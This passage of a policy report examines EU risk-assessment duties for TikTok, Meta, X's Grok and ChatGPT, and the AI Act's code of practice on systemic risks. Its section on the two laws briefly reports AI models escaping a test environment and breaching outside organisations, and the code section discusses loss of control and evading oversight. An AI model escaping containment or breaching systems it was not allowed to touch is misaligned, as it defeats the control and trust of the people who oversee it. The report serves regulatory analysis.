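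In both cases, outside sellers listed the illegal products, often by evading the marketplace's rules. The Commission still held each company responsible for assessing the risk. It also held Temu responsible for examining how its own design made the abuse worse.

### Preliminary findings against TikTok

The cases against TikTok go further, because they concern harm to people who use the app as intended. In February, the Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It suspects that a constant supply of rewarding new videos encourages people to keep scrolling without thinking, which can lead to compulsive use (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026).

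The Commission found that TikTok had disregarded important signs of such use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also considered TikTok's safeguards weak, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time reminders and parental controls take time and skill to set up. Its provisional view is that TikTok must change the service's basic design, for instance by switching off infinite scroll after a while. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" in a statement to Gizmodo (*EU says TikTok's addictive design likely violates the law*).

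The November findings concern TikTok's "For You" feed. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with one type of video, the more of that type the feed recommends. The Commission calls the result a "rabbit hole" and considers it harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

Officials told Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, that investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and followed TikTok's own rules. The investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. One video about what somebody eats in a day may be harmless, but officials argue that hundreds in a row can damage a vulnerable teenager's mental health. Removing illegal content would not prevent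 this harm, so the case tests whether a company must assess its design separately.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment, which acknowledges that repeated exposure to videos on one theme can harm well-being even when every video is within the rules. But TikTok gave one set of ratings to a broad category that included this risk, extended use and comparing oneself with others. It rated the severity "medium-high" and the probability "likely", and concluded that its safeguards reduced the overall risk from "medium-high" to "medium". TikTok's assessment contains little information on how often the feed repeats a theme or whether the videos become more extreme.

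Isola also found that TikTok's evidence didn't match its main safeguard, which spreads out similar videos that are within the rules. To support the "medium" rating, TikTok cited the number of rule-breaking videos it had removed. That number doesn't show whether a lonely user still gets five permitted videos about loneliness in a row.

Better evidence may have been available. Martin cites a Bloomberg report that TikTok kept a control group of about 10% of its users who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. Comparing that group with other users could show how well the changes work. The Knight-Georgetown Institute had already recommended that risk assessments include the results of such product experiments.

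The Commission's evidence is also hard to check. Officials have published only summaries of their findings, and they keep their test methods secret so that platforms can't game the tests. TikTok rejects the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The text of Article 34 strongly supports the Commission's view that it covers harm from lawful videos, but the claim that TikTok broke the law remains an allegation until the Commission reaches a final decision.

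Martin reports that the Commission spent two and a half years developing its methods for such investigations. In September, the Commission proposed a separate law, the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying only on engagement when they recommend content to children. Under such a ban, regulators would not have to prove for each platform that the company had assessed its feed badly.

### Preliminary findings against Meta

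The Meta case starts with criminals misusing the company's platforms. Millions of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram have drawn billions of views in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Some use AI-generated or manipulated images of public figures who appear to have made money from an investment. People who click usually land on a fraudulent page that may ask for their payment details.

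Meta had named this risk too. Watolla notes that Meta's 2024 reports added a category for deceptive and misleading behaviour to the four in the DSA. The Commission says Meta failed to assess the severity and probability of scam adverts properly and didn't examine tactics that scammers use repeatedly. It also found that the risk had stayed largely the same across Meta's first four annual reports, which suggested that the company had not learned from experience.

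The Commission proposes remedies aimed at both the scammers and the product. Meta could verify who pays for adverts, exchange warnings with banks, train its human reviewers better and make it easier for users to report large numbers of suspicious adverts. Meta "firmly" rejects the findings and says it fights scams, according to an Associated Press report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

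## Does the duty cover a chatbot that is part of a larger service?

The DSA's duty to assess risks very probably covers a chatbot that works inside a designated platform. It is less clear whether the duty covers the same chatbot on its own website, or the parts of a chatbot that have little to do with the designated service. Article 34 applies to a service and its "related systems", a term the law doesn't define.

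Article 34 of the DSA covers a chatbot if the Commission has designated the chatbot itself, if it is a feature of a designated service, or if it is a separate product with close enough ties to a designated service to count as a related system. Otherwise, the DSA doesn't require the developer to assess systemic risks, even if many teenagers confide in the chatbot.

### What counts as a related system

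By the time the Commission designated the first services in April 2023, Microsoft had added a chatbot to Bing and Snap had added one to Snapchat. In March 2024 the Commission sent formal questions about generative AI to eight designated services, including Bing, Google Search, Facebook, Snapchat and X. It asked what they were doing about fabricated answers, the viral spread of deepfakes and the manipulation of voters. The questions concerned the creation of such material as well as its spread, so the Commission evidently thought the duty might cover the tools that generate it.

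Two months later, Calvet-Bademunt and Barata (2024), in *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act*, took a narrower view. The DSA regulates companies that transmit, temporarily store or host information, and they argued that a standalone system that writes new text does none of these things. They pointed out that private messaging falls outside the DSA's rules for hosting services. A chatbot that talks to one user at a time on a platform would therefore, in principle, fall outside the rules for the platform. They considered it harder to classify a tool that a platform offers its users for making posts.

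The case for a wider reading rests on recital 84, a passage in the DSA's preamble that helps to interpret Article 34. Under the recital, which Yaşar (2026) quotes in *Digital Services Act as AI governance*, companies should focus on anything that "may contribute to the risks", including every relevant algorithmic system. A chatbot is an algorithmic system. The recital names recommender and advertising systems only as examples, and lawmakers wrote it before chatbots were common.

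Yaşar acknowledges that lawmakers designed the DSA mainly for material that outsiders put on a platform, and that material the platform generates itself doesn't fit easily.

The wider reading still seems better. The law expressly includes recommender systems, which host nothing, so a related system doesn't have to be a hosting service itself. The comparison with private messages is also weak, because a chatbot's reply comes from a product that the company trained and can change, while a message between two friends is their own speech.

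Even on this reading, it is unclear how much of a related system the company must assess. Suppose someone makes a fake nude of a classmate in a separate app owned by the same company as the platform. If they post it on the platform, the app has contributed to a risk there. If they email it to friends instead, the platform is not involved. Recital 84's reference to systems that "contribute to the risks" suggests that the company must assess only the first case. But Article 34 covers risks that stem from the service "and its related systems", which could include both.

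### How Grok made sexualised images on X

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which has owned X since March 2025. Yaşar describes three ways to use it. Anyone can tag Grok's public account in a post on X to ask a question or request a picture. X also has a private Grok chat, whose answers users can post directly. Finally, Grok has its own website and app.

The trouble began with Grok's public account on X. On 29 December 2025, X users gained a feature for altering real photos, according to The Independent. A user could reply to a woman's holiday photo, tag Grok and ask it to put her in a bikini. Grok then posted the altered picture publicly, often where the woman and her followers would see it.

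Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Many were of women and children whom users had asked Grok to undress or put in sexual poses. The women included both famous people and ordinary users of the platform.

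X first responded by warning users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Yaşar notes that the company later admitted to "lapses in safeguards".

On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), X began letting only paying users create images through Grok's public account. On 14 January it announced that nobody could use the account to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

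These limits didn't apply to Grok's own website and app. In June, Wired reporters still found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting around the restrictions were also publicly available. If the separate website legally counts as a related system, X must consider it in its risk assessment. Otherwise, X could meet its DSA duties by fixing only what happens on X.

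This kind of harm requires people who ask for the pictures, a model that can make them and a product that publishes them. Tools for making fake nudes already existed, but the experts Conger and colleagues consulted said the public setting and the scale were new. For comparison, one of the largest forums for such material hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023. The public setting and the scale both came from building the tool into a large platform, and an assessment of the image model alone would probably have missed them.

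### How researchers estimated the number of images

The most widely quoted figures on Grok's sexualised images come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made over about 11 days from 29 December and used an AI tool to help sort them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the centre classed 12,995 images (65%) as sexualised, and 101 (0.5%) as sexualised images of people who were likely to be children. By applying these percentages to all 4.6 million images Grok made in the period, the centre estimated that it had made about 3 million sexualised images and 23,338 of children.

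These totals are estimates, and the one for children is less certain because it is based on only 101 images. Even if the centre judged every age correctly, sampling error means the true number could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. Some later articles wrongly present the estimate as a minimum by saying "at least" 23,000.

The total of 3 million depends much more on the definition of a sexualized image than on sampling error. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the CCDH counted realistic pictures of people in sexual positions, but also of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. It didn't look at the prompts, so the total includes altered photos of people who had not consented, pictures of invented people, and perhaps some pictures that users made of themselves.

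Two other studies used different methods. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to classify those images as sexual or not. They ran both on 525,000 images from the first week of January and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, examined 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January. Of these, 53% showed someone wearing very little, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

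The studies cover different dates and use different definitions, so their percentages should differ. But all three found that such pictures made up a large share of what Grok produced. That finding is more useful for a risk assessment than an exact total, and X could have learned it with far less work. A few hundred test requests before the launch would have shown whether Grok undressed people in pictures when asked. The Commission later fined Temu partly for failing to gather this kind of evidence.

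### The Commission's investigation of Grok

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service. These risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and serious harm to physical and mental well-being. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), they "seem to have materialised".

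The Commission will also look at whether X assessed Grok's functions before launching them, as the DSA requires for any function likely to have a critical impact. At the same time, the Commission extended its December 2023 investigation of the system that recommends posts on X. The MediaLaws commentary *The Commission Moves on Grok* suggests that the Commission is concerned about the combined effect of Grok's text, its images and its role in those recommendations.

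Yaşar notes that Grok had reportedly offered a "spicy mode" for sexually explicit images for months before the sharp rise in such images that followed Musk's post. A company that knew this had good reason to test what would happen when anyone could send the chatbot a photo of somebody else and have the result published. X might reply that nobody could have foreseen millions of such images from one new feature. The rise is easier to see in hindsight, but a company would not need to predict its scale to have a reason to test.

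The Commission's announcement refers to "Grok's functionalities in the X service" and doesn't use the term "related system". This makes the Commission's case simpler, because the public account and the private chat are features that people use on X, and it can treat them as part of the service without defining the disputed term. The Commission may then never have to decide how the law applies to Grok's own website and app.

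In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) argues that the Commission should settle this wider question. In a study of the legal and technical links between X and Grok, Vergnolle found that X offers Grok in three variants and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system. X should therefore have assessed it, but none of the three annual reports X has published under the DSA mentions Grok as a risk.

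This criticism applies better to X's later reports than to the first. The 2023 assessment describes the service at the end of July that year, before Grok was part of it. X began to deploy Grok for text, images and notes on users' posts in 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). Omitting Grok from the later reports is much harder to justify, because by then the chatbot was a prominent part of the platform.

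X's public statements in January covered its users' conduct and its own safeguards but not the scope of its risk assessments. X wrote that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. It didn't respond when Conger and colleagues asked for comment.

Vergnolle also objects to how X assessed child safety in general. The reports deal mostly with age checks and minors' access to the platform. One calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rates its spread as a "low risk item". Age checks don't protect a child whose photo a stranger alters, since that child may not have an account. An assessment limited to children who use X would have missed this harm even if it had included Grok.

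The investigation was still open in early December 2026, when Vergnolle described it as a test of whether companies can leave integrated services out of their reports. At present, companies decide what belongs in their assessments, and the regulator can object only afterwards. In Grok's case, the regulator objected four weeks after the photo feature appeared.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

Unlike X, which is a platform that added a chatbot, ChatGPT is a chatbot that added a search engine. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

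*What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains the legal basis for the designation. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT gained this ability when OpenAI connected it to the web. OpenAI reports 159.1 million monthly users of the search function in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold of 45 million for designation.

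But these people are only some of ChatGPT's users in the EU, and even they don't search every time. Someone who asks about today's train strikes gets an answer from the web. If the same person then writes about a quarrel with their sister, the model may reply without searching. The Commission calls a product with both functions a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine observe that the designation doesn't appear to separate the two.

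This leaves two plausible views of what OpenAI must assess.

On the narrower view, the duty covers only search. Snapchat's designation offers some support for this, because the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking functions and not for its messaging service, although both are in one app. By analogy, OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's designation excludes private conversations that involve no search.

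The wider view is that the chat function is a related system. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for this but don't develop it in detail. The strongest argument is probably that chat and search are closely connected. They share a window and a conversation, so a web result can shape the advice that follows, and details from earlier in the chat can shape the next search. Users may not notice when ChatGPT switches between them.

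Two differences between Snapchat and ChatGPT weaken the comparison. Snapchat carries messages between people, while in ChatGPT, OpenAI's own product writes the replies. Snapchat's users can also easily tell a private message from a public post. The comparison still shows that the Commission can designate an app even if the strictest rules don't apply to all its functions.

The answer matters most for design harms.

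| Possible harm | If only search counts | If chat counts too |
|---|---|---|
| An answer drawn from the web gives the wrong voting date | Covered | Covered |
| News sites lose readers because ChatGPT summarises their articles | Covered | Covered |
| A search for diet advice leads a teenager to dangerous material | Covered | Covered |
| A user becomes dependent on the chatbot after months of personal conversation | Mostly not covered | Covered |
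| The chatbot agrees with a user's delusions without searching the web | Probably not covered | Covered |

The last two harms are among people's main worries about chatbots. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. If the same share applied to the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function each month, that would be about 240,000 people. This figure is rough, because monthly users include less frequent users. But a definition that left out most of the conversations in which attachment develops would defeat much of the purpose of assessing harm to mental well-being.

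The narrower view would still require a fairly broad assessment. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the model's design, from its training data to how it ranks and cites sources, affects the quality of everything ChatGPT tells people who search. So OpenAI would have to examine the model to the extent that it affects search. For example, if training makes the model too agreeable, it may present a conspiracy theory more favourably to someone who already believes it.

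OpenAI must also assess its advertising system. Shortly before the designation, the company announced that businesses would be able to advertise in ChatGPT across Europe. Adverts next to search results raise familiar problems, such as scams. A chatbot may have far more information about a person than a search engine does, including that they are lonely or in debt, so an assessment should consider how the advertising system uses such information.

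The designation gives outsiders some means of checking OpenAI's work. Approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks and whether the company's safeguards are adequate. Other researchers have a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. Vermeulen and Lemoine cite AlgorithmWatch, a civil society organisation already using such access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Personal conversations, where dependence would mainly show up, will be much harder to study because they are private.

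The duties apply from January 2027, four months after the Commission's notification, but the public may not learn how OpenAI has defined the scope until much later. The first designated services published their assessments about 19 months after designation. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's first assessment would come out in spring 2028.

### How the DSA and the AI Act divide the work

The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks, so one chatbot can fall under both the AI Act and the DSA. Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to prevent duplicate work. Under the recital, a model embedded in a designated platform or search engine is subject to the DSA's rules on risk. The matching duties in the AI Act "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover "emerge and are identified" in the model.

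Yaşar writes as if this presumption applies whenever a company embeds such a model in a designated service. CMPF, a research centre on media freedom, describes it as a benefit for companies that comply with the DSA's rules on risk. If embedding the model were enough, X could leave Grok out of its DSA reports and the law would still presume that xAI had met its duties under the AI Act. Nobody would have assessed the chatbot under either law. CMPF's reading is more convincing because it avoids this absurd result.

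The exception has a weakness too, because it applies only after somebody identifies a risk, and a company that follows only the DSA has little reason to look for risks outside it. Bing's assessors, for instance, might test whether its chatbot invents facts about a candidate, but they would not normally test whether the underlying model could break into a computer network by itself.

Such a risk has already materialised. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Anthropic reported similar breaches of three organisations. The Commission has asked both companies for information and, according to Bloomberg, is preparing formal investigations under the AI Act. Because OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during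 testing and not while the public was using ChatGPT, even a thorough assessment of the search engine could have missed it.

The DSA is better suited than the AI Act to harms like Grok's fake nudes. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) points out that the AI Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models. Less advanced image models can also make fake nudes, so a company could argue that this harm isn't a systemic risk under the AI Act. The DSA has no such limit. It also directs attention to how a platform spreads the pictures, and Hacker and colleagues call Grok a nearly perfect example of a risk that comes from combining a model with a platform.

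They conclude that the presumption can work only if a single assessment examines the model and the platform together. A company that adds a chatbot to its search engine would have to assess how the chatbot changes the way people find information, and how many people one of the model's errors could reach. It would also have to look for risks that neither part creates alone. The standard is sensible, but recital 118 doesn't spell it out, and X's reports show how far a company's own assessment can fall short of it.

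The Commission supervises both sets of duties. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata note that its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, belongs to the same department that enforces the DSA. This should make it easier to share evidence, although they worry about giving a political body so much influence over speech. When the Grok investigation began in January 2026, the DSA was the only one of the two laws the Commission could enforce against X, because the AI Office's enforcement powers didn't start until 2 August.

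In late 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of changes to the AI Act that would have strengthened the DSA's priority. Hacker and colleagues read recital 15 of the proposal as leaving advance investigations of combined services entirely to the Commission's DSA team. That team knows most about feeds and adverts, but it would then also have to recognise when a model poses a risk that needs a different kind of test.

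In 2026, the EU amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images. National authorities and the AI Office have shared responsibility for enforcing the ban since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the same day, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about the availability of apps that make these images on their services. It also asked whether the companies had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence.

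These requests suggest that the DSA could also reach a standalone chatbot through the app stores that offer it. An app store has to assess the risks of its own service, including the spread of illegal products. Apple and Google still offered the Grok app in January, while it reportedly continued to undress people in photos. Even if the app isn't a related system of X, Apple and Google may have to consider it when they assess their stores.

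## What does the EU's AI Act require developers of the most capable models to assess?

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", which it defines as large-scale risks specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must always assess four of them: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, such as discrimination or harm to mental health. But a risk that older models pose to the same degree probably doesn't count, so the Act covers harms from model capabilities much better than harms from product design. The Digital Services Act instead focuses on risks from the design and use of large services.

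### Which models the duties apply to

These duties apply only to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission can also add a model that it considers equivalent in capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, such as the model's size and number of users.

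Capability is hard to measure, so the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a substitute. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers). Ten thousand chips, each doing a million billion of these a second, would reach the threshold in less than 12 days.

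The threshold is a rough guide. Hacker and colleagues point out that training has become more efficient, and that the threshold could exclude a smaller model built deep into critical infrastructure but include a larger one that few organisations use.

A developer whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission, but may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues conclude from the structure of the Act that advanced capabilities alone are not enough for systemic risk, since a model with nearly perfect safeguards might pose none. The developer's right to argue for an exception supports this reading, but the wording of Article 51 counts against it, because a model has to meet only one of the article's conditions.

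Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including through red-teaming; assess and mitigate systemic risks, including their sources; record serious incidents and report them without undue delay; and protect the model and the hardware against intruders. The risk assessment must cover the model's development, release and use, so a developer can't leave out a systemic risk just because it depends on a criminal misusing the model.

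### What makes a risk "specific" to advanced models

Article 3(65) sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products other companies build on it.

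The reference to the market could exclude harms with little economic effect, such as an insult to someone's dignity. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader reading, in which fundamental rights are part of the rules that make up the EU market. This seems right, since the definition lists harm to fundamental rights as a way of affecting the market.

The word "specific" excludes far more. Hacker and colleagues describe three ways to read it:

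- The whole category of risk must be specific to the most advanced models. Cyberattacks would then not count, because older models can also help with them. Hardly any risk would.
- The level of risk must be specific to them. A risk counts if its probability and severity, taken together, are significantly higher with the most advanced models than with less advanced ones.
- The risk must come from an ability that the most advanced models have, even if older models have it too. Writing text is such an ability, so false statements and large-scale discrimination could count.

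Hacker and colleagues would like the law to be more open, but they conclude that the reading based on the level of risk prevails. It fits the Act's definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity, and recital 110 in the preamble, according to which systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. The broadest reading conflicts with Article 51, which uses benchmarks and huge amounts of computation to identify high-impact capabilities. These criteria would make little sense if high-impact capabilities included ordinary writing. The Commission's guidelines also treat these capabilities as specific to the most advanced models.

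Suppose an older model enables 1 in 1,000 would-be attackers to complete a difficult step in making a weapon, and the newest model enables 1 in 50. The risk has grown twentyfold, so it is specific to the newest model. Now suppose 19 in 20 people who try to make a convincing fake nude succeed with either model. The newest model doesn't increase this risk, so the risk doesn't count as specific to it, however many people are hurt.

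This is a version of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do. The usual problem is choosing what to compare the model with, and the Act doesn't settle whether that should be a model from three years ago or a competitor's model from last month. If developers always chose a recent model, each increase could look insignificant while the total kept growing. Ten releases that each raised a risk by 20% would together raise it about sixfold.

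A related problem, according to Hacker and colleagues, is that a model can drop out of the class of most advanced models when better ones appear, although it is as dangerous as before and companies use it in the same ways. They suggest defining systemic risk by the harm alone, and then stating openly which models the duties cover. Lawmakers could still exempt small companies or less capable models as a policy choice, without implying that the exempted models are safe.

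### How the code of practice identifies risks

The code of practice, not the Act itself, explains how to find systemic risks. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers risk assessment and combines a compulsory list of risks with an open search for others.

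The compulsory list, in Appendix 1.4, contains four "specified systemic risks":

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, including help that makes such weapons much easier to obtain or more destructive
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure
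- harmful manipulation, defined as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers

A company that signs the chapter must assess all four risks, without first having to decide whether they are systemic. Weapons and cyberattacks usually involve someone who misuses the model. Loss of control doesn't, and manipulation can happen with or without misuse.

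In the open search, the developer lists other risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must draw on examples in Appendix 1.1, which include risks to mental health, non-discrimination, privacy, the environment and democratic processes. The examples also include child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

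The developer then tests each candidate risk against the three conditions in Article 3(65), which are the essential characteristics of a systemic risk. Six other characteristics contribute to the judgement: whether the risk grows with capability, grows with the model's reach, develops quickly, sets off further risks, is hard to reverse, or allows a few people to do disproportionate damage. Samwald and colleagues don't require a risk to have a set number of these six. But they treat only the first three as essential, so a risk that develops quickly and is hard to reverse can still fail the test because it isn't specific to advanced models.

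The developer also looks at where each risk comes from. Appendix 1.3 lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 other sources of risk, and the list includes user misuse, product design and model capabilities.

| Source of harm | Where it appears | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model capabilities | Appendix 1.3.1 | Hacking, help with weapons, deception, evading human oversight |
| Product design | Appendices 1.3.2 and 1.3.3 | Discriminatory bias, unreliability, access to tools, level of human oversight, how the developer releases the model |
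| User misuse | Appendix 1.3.3 | Number, ability and motivation of malicious actors, safeguards that users can remove, use for tasks that don't suit the model |

The row for product design is the least complete. None of the 37 entries is a feature that keeps people talking to the model, such as long-term memory or a flattering personality. A developer could put flattery under "misalignment with human values", and the appendix allows for sources that it doesn't name. But a developer who only worked through the list would be much more likely to think of hacking than of users withdrawing from their friends.

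The gap exists partly because the chapter applies to models and not to the products built on them. Developers must still consider those products, because Samwald and colleagues require tests to match how people are expected to use the model, including the tools it will have. Testers must also be at least as good as the scenario's attackers at getting dangerous help out of the model. If a criminal gang could retrain a model to remove its refusals, for example, testing only the public version would not be enough.

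### How four harms fare under the code

Help with a biological weapon is the simplest case, because it is on the compulsory list and every signatory must assess it. To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the developer still has to work out how much help the model gives.

Non-consensual intimate images are among the examples for the open search, so a developer whose model can make images would have to consider them. These images spread fast and are almost impossible to remove completely. But they will probably fail the essential test, because less advanced models can make them too. The best counter-argument is that newer models make the abuse worse, for instance by producing realistic video from one photo. A developer would need evidence to assess this, but one that wanted to leave the risk out would have little reason to collect it.

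Emotional dependence is harder to classify. Public mental health is among the examples, and a product with hundreds of millions of users has the necessary reach, so the classification depends on whether more capable models cause more dependence. They might, since a model that remembers more and talks more naturally is more pleasant to talk to. But people also grew attached to companion apps that ran on much weaker models, and nobody has measured how the effect changes with capability.

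Developers might also have to assess dependence if it counts as a form of harmful manipulation. Samwald and colleagues mention influence over many turns of conversation and influence that people can't reasonably detect. Companion apps that try to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye come close to this. It is arguable whether such behaviour is "strategic". If a company trained its model to keep people online and the model learned to use guilt, the company had a strategy, but perhaps not one of distorting anyone's beliefs. A chatbot that is merely pleasant and always available would probably not count as manipulative.

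The fourth harm is biased hiring advice. Suppose 5,000 companies ask the same model to compare job applicants, and it slightly underrates people with foreign names. Non-discrimination is among the examples, and Appendix 1.3.2 lists discriminatory bias as a propensity. But older models are biased too, and a newer one may be less biased. The risk therefore doesn't qualify under the reading that Hacker and colleagues think prevails.

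A developer could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion. Companies let a model sort job applicants by itself only once it is capable enough, so greater capabilities increase both the number of people affected and the chance that nobody checks the result. Hacker and colleagues warn that one biased model can distort decisions in many sectors at once. The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, including those meant for recruitment, but lawmakers have postponed these rules to 2027 and 2028. The rules also fit a specialised recruitment tool better than a general chatbot that a manager asks for advice.

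So only one of the four harms is certain to get a full assessment. Developers must consider the other three, but can often find a defensible reason not to assess them fully.

### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The first draft of the code, from November 2024, listed six compulsory risks. Four of them make up the current list, with some changes of wording. The other two were large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research.

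By the third draft, in March 2025, neither discrimination nor the automation of AI research had its own entry in the compulsory part. Discrimination had moved to the risks that companies were to consider for further assessment. The compulsory part of the final text still covers the automation of AI research, as a capability to examine and a possible cause of loss of control.

Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge of technology. They argued that the Act already required the largest developers to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and that a code could not make this voluntary. Civil society groups made a similar complaint. The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, for example, objected to leaving companies so much choice over whether to assess risks to fundamental rights.

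Industry pressed for a lighter code that would not go beyond the Act. According to Hacker and colleagues, the main disagreement was over whether to include only extreme risks to society or also risks to fundamental rights, which are more likely to occur now and to affect many vulnerable people. Opponents argued that including risks to fundamental rights would create more uncertainty for developers and make their costs harder to calculate.

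Each side had some support in the law. Recital 110 lists harmful bias and discrimination among the dangers of these models, along with weapons and cyberattacks. But a recital only helps to interpret the law, and the binding definition in Article 3(65) limits systemic risks to those specific to advanced capabilities. Anyone who relied on that limit had a good legal reason to treat discrimination differently from weapons.

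The final text of July 2025 was a compromise. It did not restore discrimination to the compulsory list, but it did firmly commit signatories to look beyond that list. They "will identify" any further systemic risks by following the process.

Hacker and colleagues still see a "fundamental rights gap". They argue that large-scale discrimination and the mass production of false information could threaten society as much as the four specified risks do. They acknowledge that developers can identify these harms through the open search, but are unsure whether developers and the AI Office will do so in practice.

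The reply is that the gap is smaller than it looks, because fundamental rights are one of the five types of risk that every signatory must consider, and the listed capabilities include any that "could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". The Commission also seems to take a broad view. Its July 2026 announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks.

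This answers the claim that the code ignores fundamental rights, but a developer can still follow the process correctly by listing discrimination, deciding that it isn't specific to advanced capabilities and going no further. This is due more to the definition in Article 3(65) of the Act than to the code. The drafters could have put discrimination on the compulsory list, as they first proposed, but they could not change the definition, so a company might have challenged the requirement as going beyond the law.

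Other laws reduce the harm from this gap. For example, a rejected applicant can sue an employer for discrimination regardless of what the AI Act requires. But lawsuits come after the harm, and most applicants would never learn that a chatbot had ranked them.

### ESM3, a dangerous capability outside the rules

The Act's scope apparently doesn't include every model that could help to make a biological weapon, even though it is based on capabilities. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine a family of models that design proteins. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein, or keywords for what the protein should do, and the model fills in the rest as a sequence of building blocks or a three-dimensional structure. Researchers can use it to develop medicines. Anyone can download the smallest version, but the two larger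 ones are available only through a service that filters requests.

Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. They call these judgements subjective. Researchers disagree about the danger, and some whom they cite think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk. Even with a design, an attacker would still need a laboratory and the skill to use it.

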